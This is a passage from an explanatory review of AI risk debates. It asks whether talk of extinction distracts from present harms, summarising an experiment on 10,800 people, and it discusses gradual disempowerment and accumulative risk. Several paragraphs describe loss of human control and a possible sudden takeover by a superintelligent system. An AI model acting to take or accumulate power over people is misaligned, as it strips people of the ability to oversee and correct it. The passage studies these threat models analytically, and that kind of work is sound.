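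### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

According to *Big bang, low bar*, a critical reply, a Nature editorial published after the open letters of 2023 told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The distraction argument is that attention and money are limited, so talk of extinction takes them away from people whom AI is already harming. Such talk can also suit companies, which may prefer to discuss a hypothetical superintelligence instead of their current products.

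In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) break down the argument that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms, and find most of its steps unsupported. Investment in AI rose along with talk of extinction, but ChatGPT probably caused both. Politicians kept working on present harms. For example, California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

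This is good evidence that present harms did not disappear from politics, but it can't show whether politicians would have done more about them if nobody had mentioned extinction. Uuk, a co-author, has a stake in the answer because the Future of Life Institute, Uuk's employer, campaigns on extreme risks. The team accepts that some trade-offs exist. For example, removing biased material from training data may help people who face discrimination now but do little to prevent a loss of control.

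In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) of the University of Zurich tested part of the argument with three experiments in 2024. They randomly divided 10,800 people in the United States and Britain into groups. One group read five news headlines and short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants in February then rated what AI could cause, those in May rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter, and those in June rated all three.

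The table shows how reading about existential threats changed average ratings compared with the control group. A dash means the paper reports no figure.

| What participants rated | February (3,000 people) | May (3,000 people) | June (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's ability to cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
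| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people more worried about existential harm without consistently lowering concern about present harms, which people still rated higher on ability and likelihood. The exception was a fall of 0.42 points in May, which narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The larger June experiment found no such fall, so the May result was probably due to chance, though a small effect remains possible.

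The ratings are a rather weak test of distraction, because participants could give every risk a high score. Newspapers and ministers have limited space and time, so they have to choose. The earlier experiments also asked people to rank risks, which is closer to a real choice, but the paper bases its conclusion on the ratings. Five headlines also can't reproduce years of news coverage. Hoes told SciTechDaily that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones, and the results support that cautious wording.

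The experiments measured the public's attitudes, not how researchers spend their time or how funders spend their money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, also treats the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question. The evidence on these effects is thin. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, which found that organisations working on AI ethics continued to receive funding and that public interest in the subject had held steady or grown. However, these organisations' funding might have grown faster without the competition.

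An estimated 1% to 3% of AI publications concern safety, which suggests that extinction research had not taken over the field by 2023. It could still have drawn people and grants from the much smaller group working on AI's social harms. Finding out would require tracing where safety researchers and their funding came from. Research on present harms would have lost little if most of these researchers had previously worked on making AI more capable, but the critics would have a much better case if they had worked on discrimination or privacy.

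### Whether dependence is how people would lose control

The argument over priorities assumes that present harms and a loss of control are separate problems. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how ordinary dependence on AI could lead to a permanent loss of human power without any AI system rebelling. Bengio and colleagues had already warned that AI systems would not need to plot for influence if people freely gave it to them.

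Kulveit's team starts from the premise that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. Coffee is easy to buy because customers have money, and most of them have it because somebody needs their work. If AI does the work more cheaply, less income goes to workers, and companies have less reason to produce what ordinary people want. A government that taxes AI profits instead of wages also has less reason to listen to its citizens. People could still vote, but companies could use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion.

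Competition makes over-reliance on AI hard to stop, because a firm that checks every AI decision may lose customers to one that doesn't. People may also stop learning skills they expect AI to replace, which could itself lead to more automation. If few students train as radiologists for that reason, hospitals will need AI whether or not it is ready.

The AI systems might deserve all the trust people place in them, so this is not always over-reliance in the usual sense. Even if each firm is right to delegate a decision, people could still lose influence overall. Checking AI advice more carefully, the usual remedy for over-reliance, would therefore not be enough. Kulveit and colleagues think that making each AI system follow its designer's intentions would not be enough either, and that nobody has a plausible plan to stop the process.

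*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. This is a serious gap, because if mass unemployment caused unrest or left companies with too few customers, investment in AI might collapse long before people had lost control. Voters could also demand a share of AI profits while they still had influence. Kulveit's team replies that people might stay prosperous and still lose their say over the economy, and that prosperity could hide the change.

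There is little sign so far of the first step, in which income stops flowing to workers. Thompson noted in 2026 that American unemployment was below 5% and that employment was rising even in some jobs that had seemed easy to automate. In the Claude conversations the Stanford group studied, people still set the direction nearly three quarters of the time. But these AI systems can't yet replace most workers, so the figures are weak evidence about what better systems would do.

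Kasirzadeh proposes another connection between present and existential risks. She contrasts "decisive" risk, a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with "accumulative" risk, in which smaller harms weaken society until a shock causes a collapse it can't recover from. For example, if fake videos had destroyed trust in the news and automation had left many people without work, a cyberattack on the power grid that a healthy country would survive might bring down the government. An earlier paper, *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), similarly argued that AI's present harms could make other existential dangers worse.

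Kasirzadeh believes that gradual damage from AI could become existential, and that this view can reconcile people who fear extinction with those who worry about social harms. Narayanan and Kapoor share her interest in gradual damage but think it unlikely to become existential. Societies have recovered from wars and depressions, so anyone who claims that AI's harms would prevent recovery needs to explain what makes those harms different. Kasirzadeh also does not say where the critical threshold lies, which makes it hard to tell whether a society is approaching it.

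If she is right, work against fraud and disinformation also lowers existential risk, and the two camps have less reason to compete, though they would still have to divide a limited budget. The 2022 paper leaves estimates of the relevant likelihoods to future research. Without those estimates, nobody can say whether a dollar spent on preventing fraud lowers existential risk more than a dollar spent on keeping AI systems under control.
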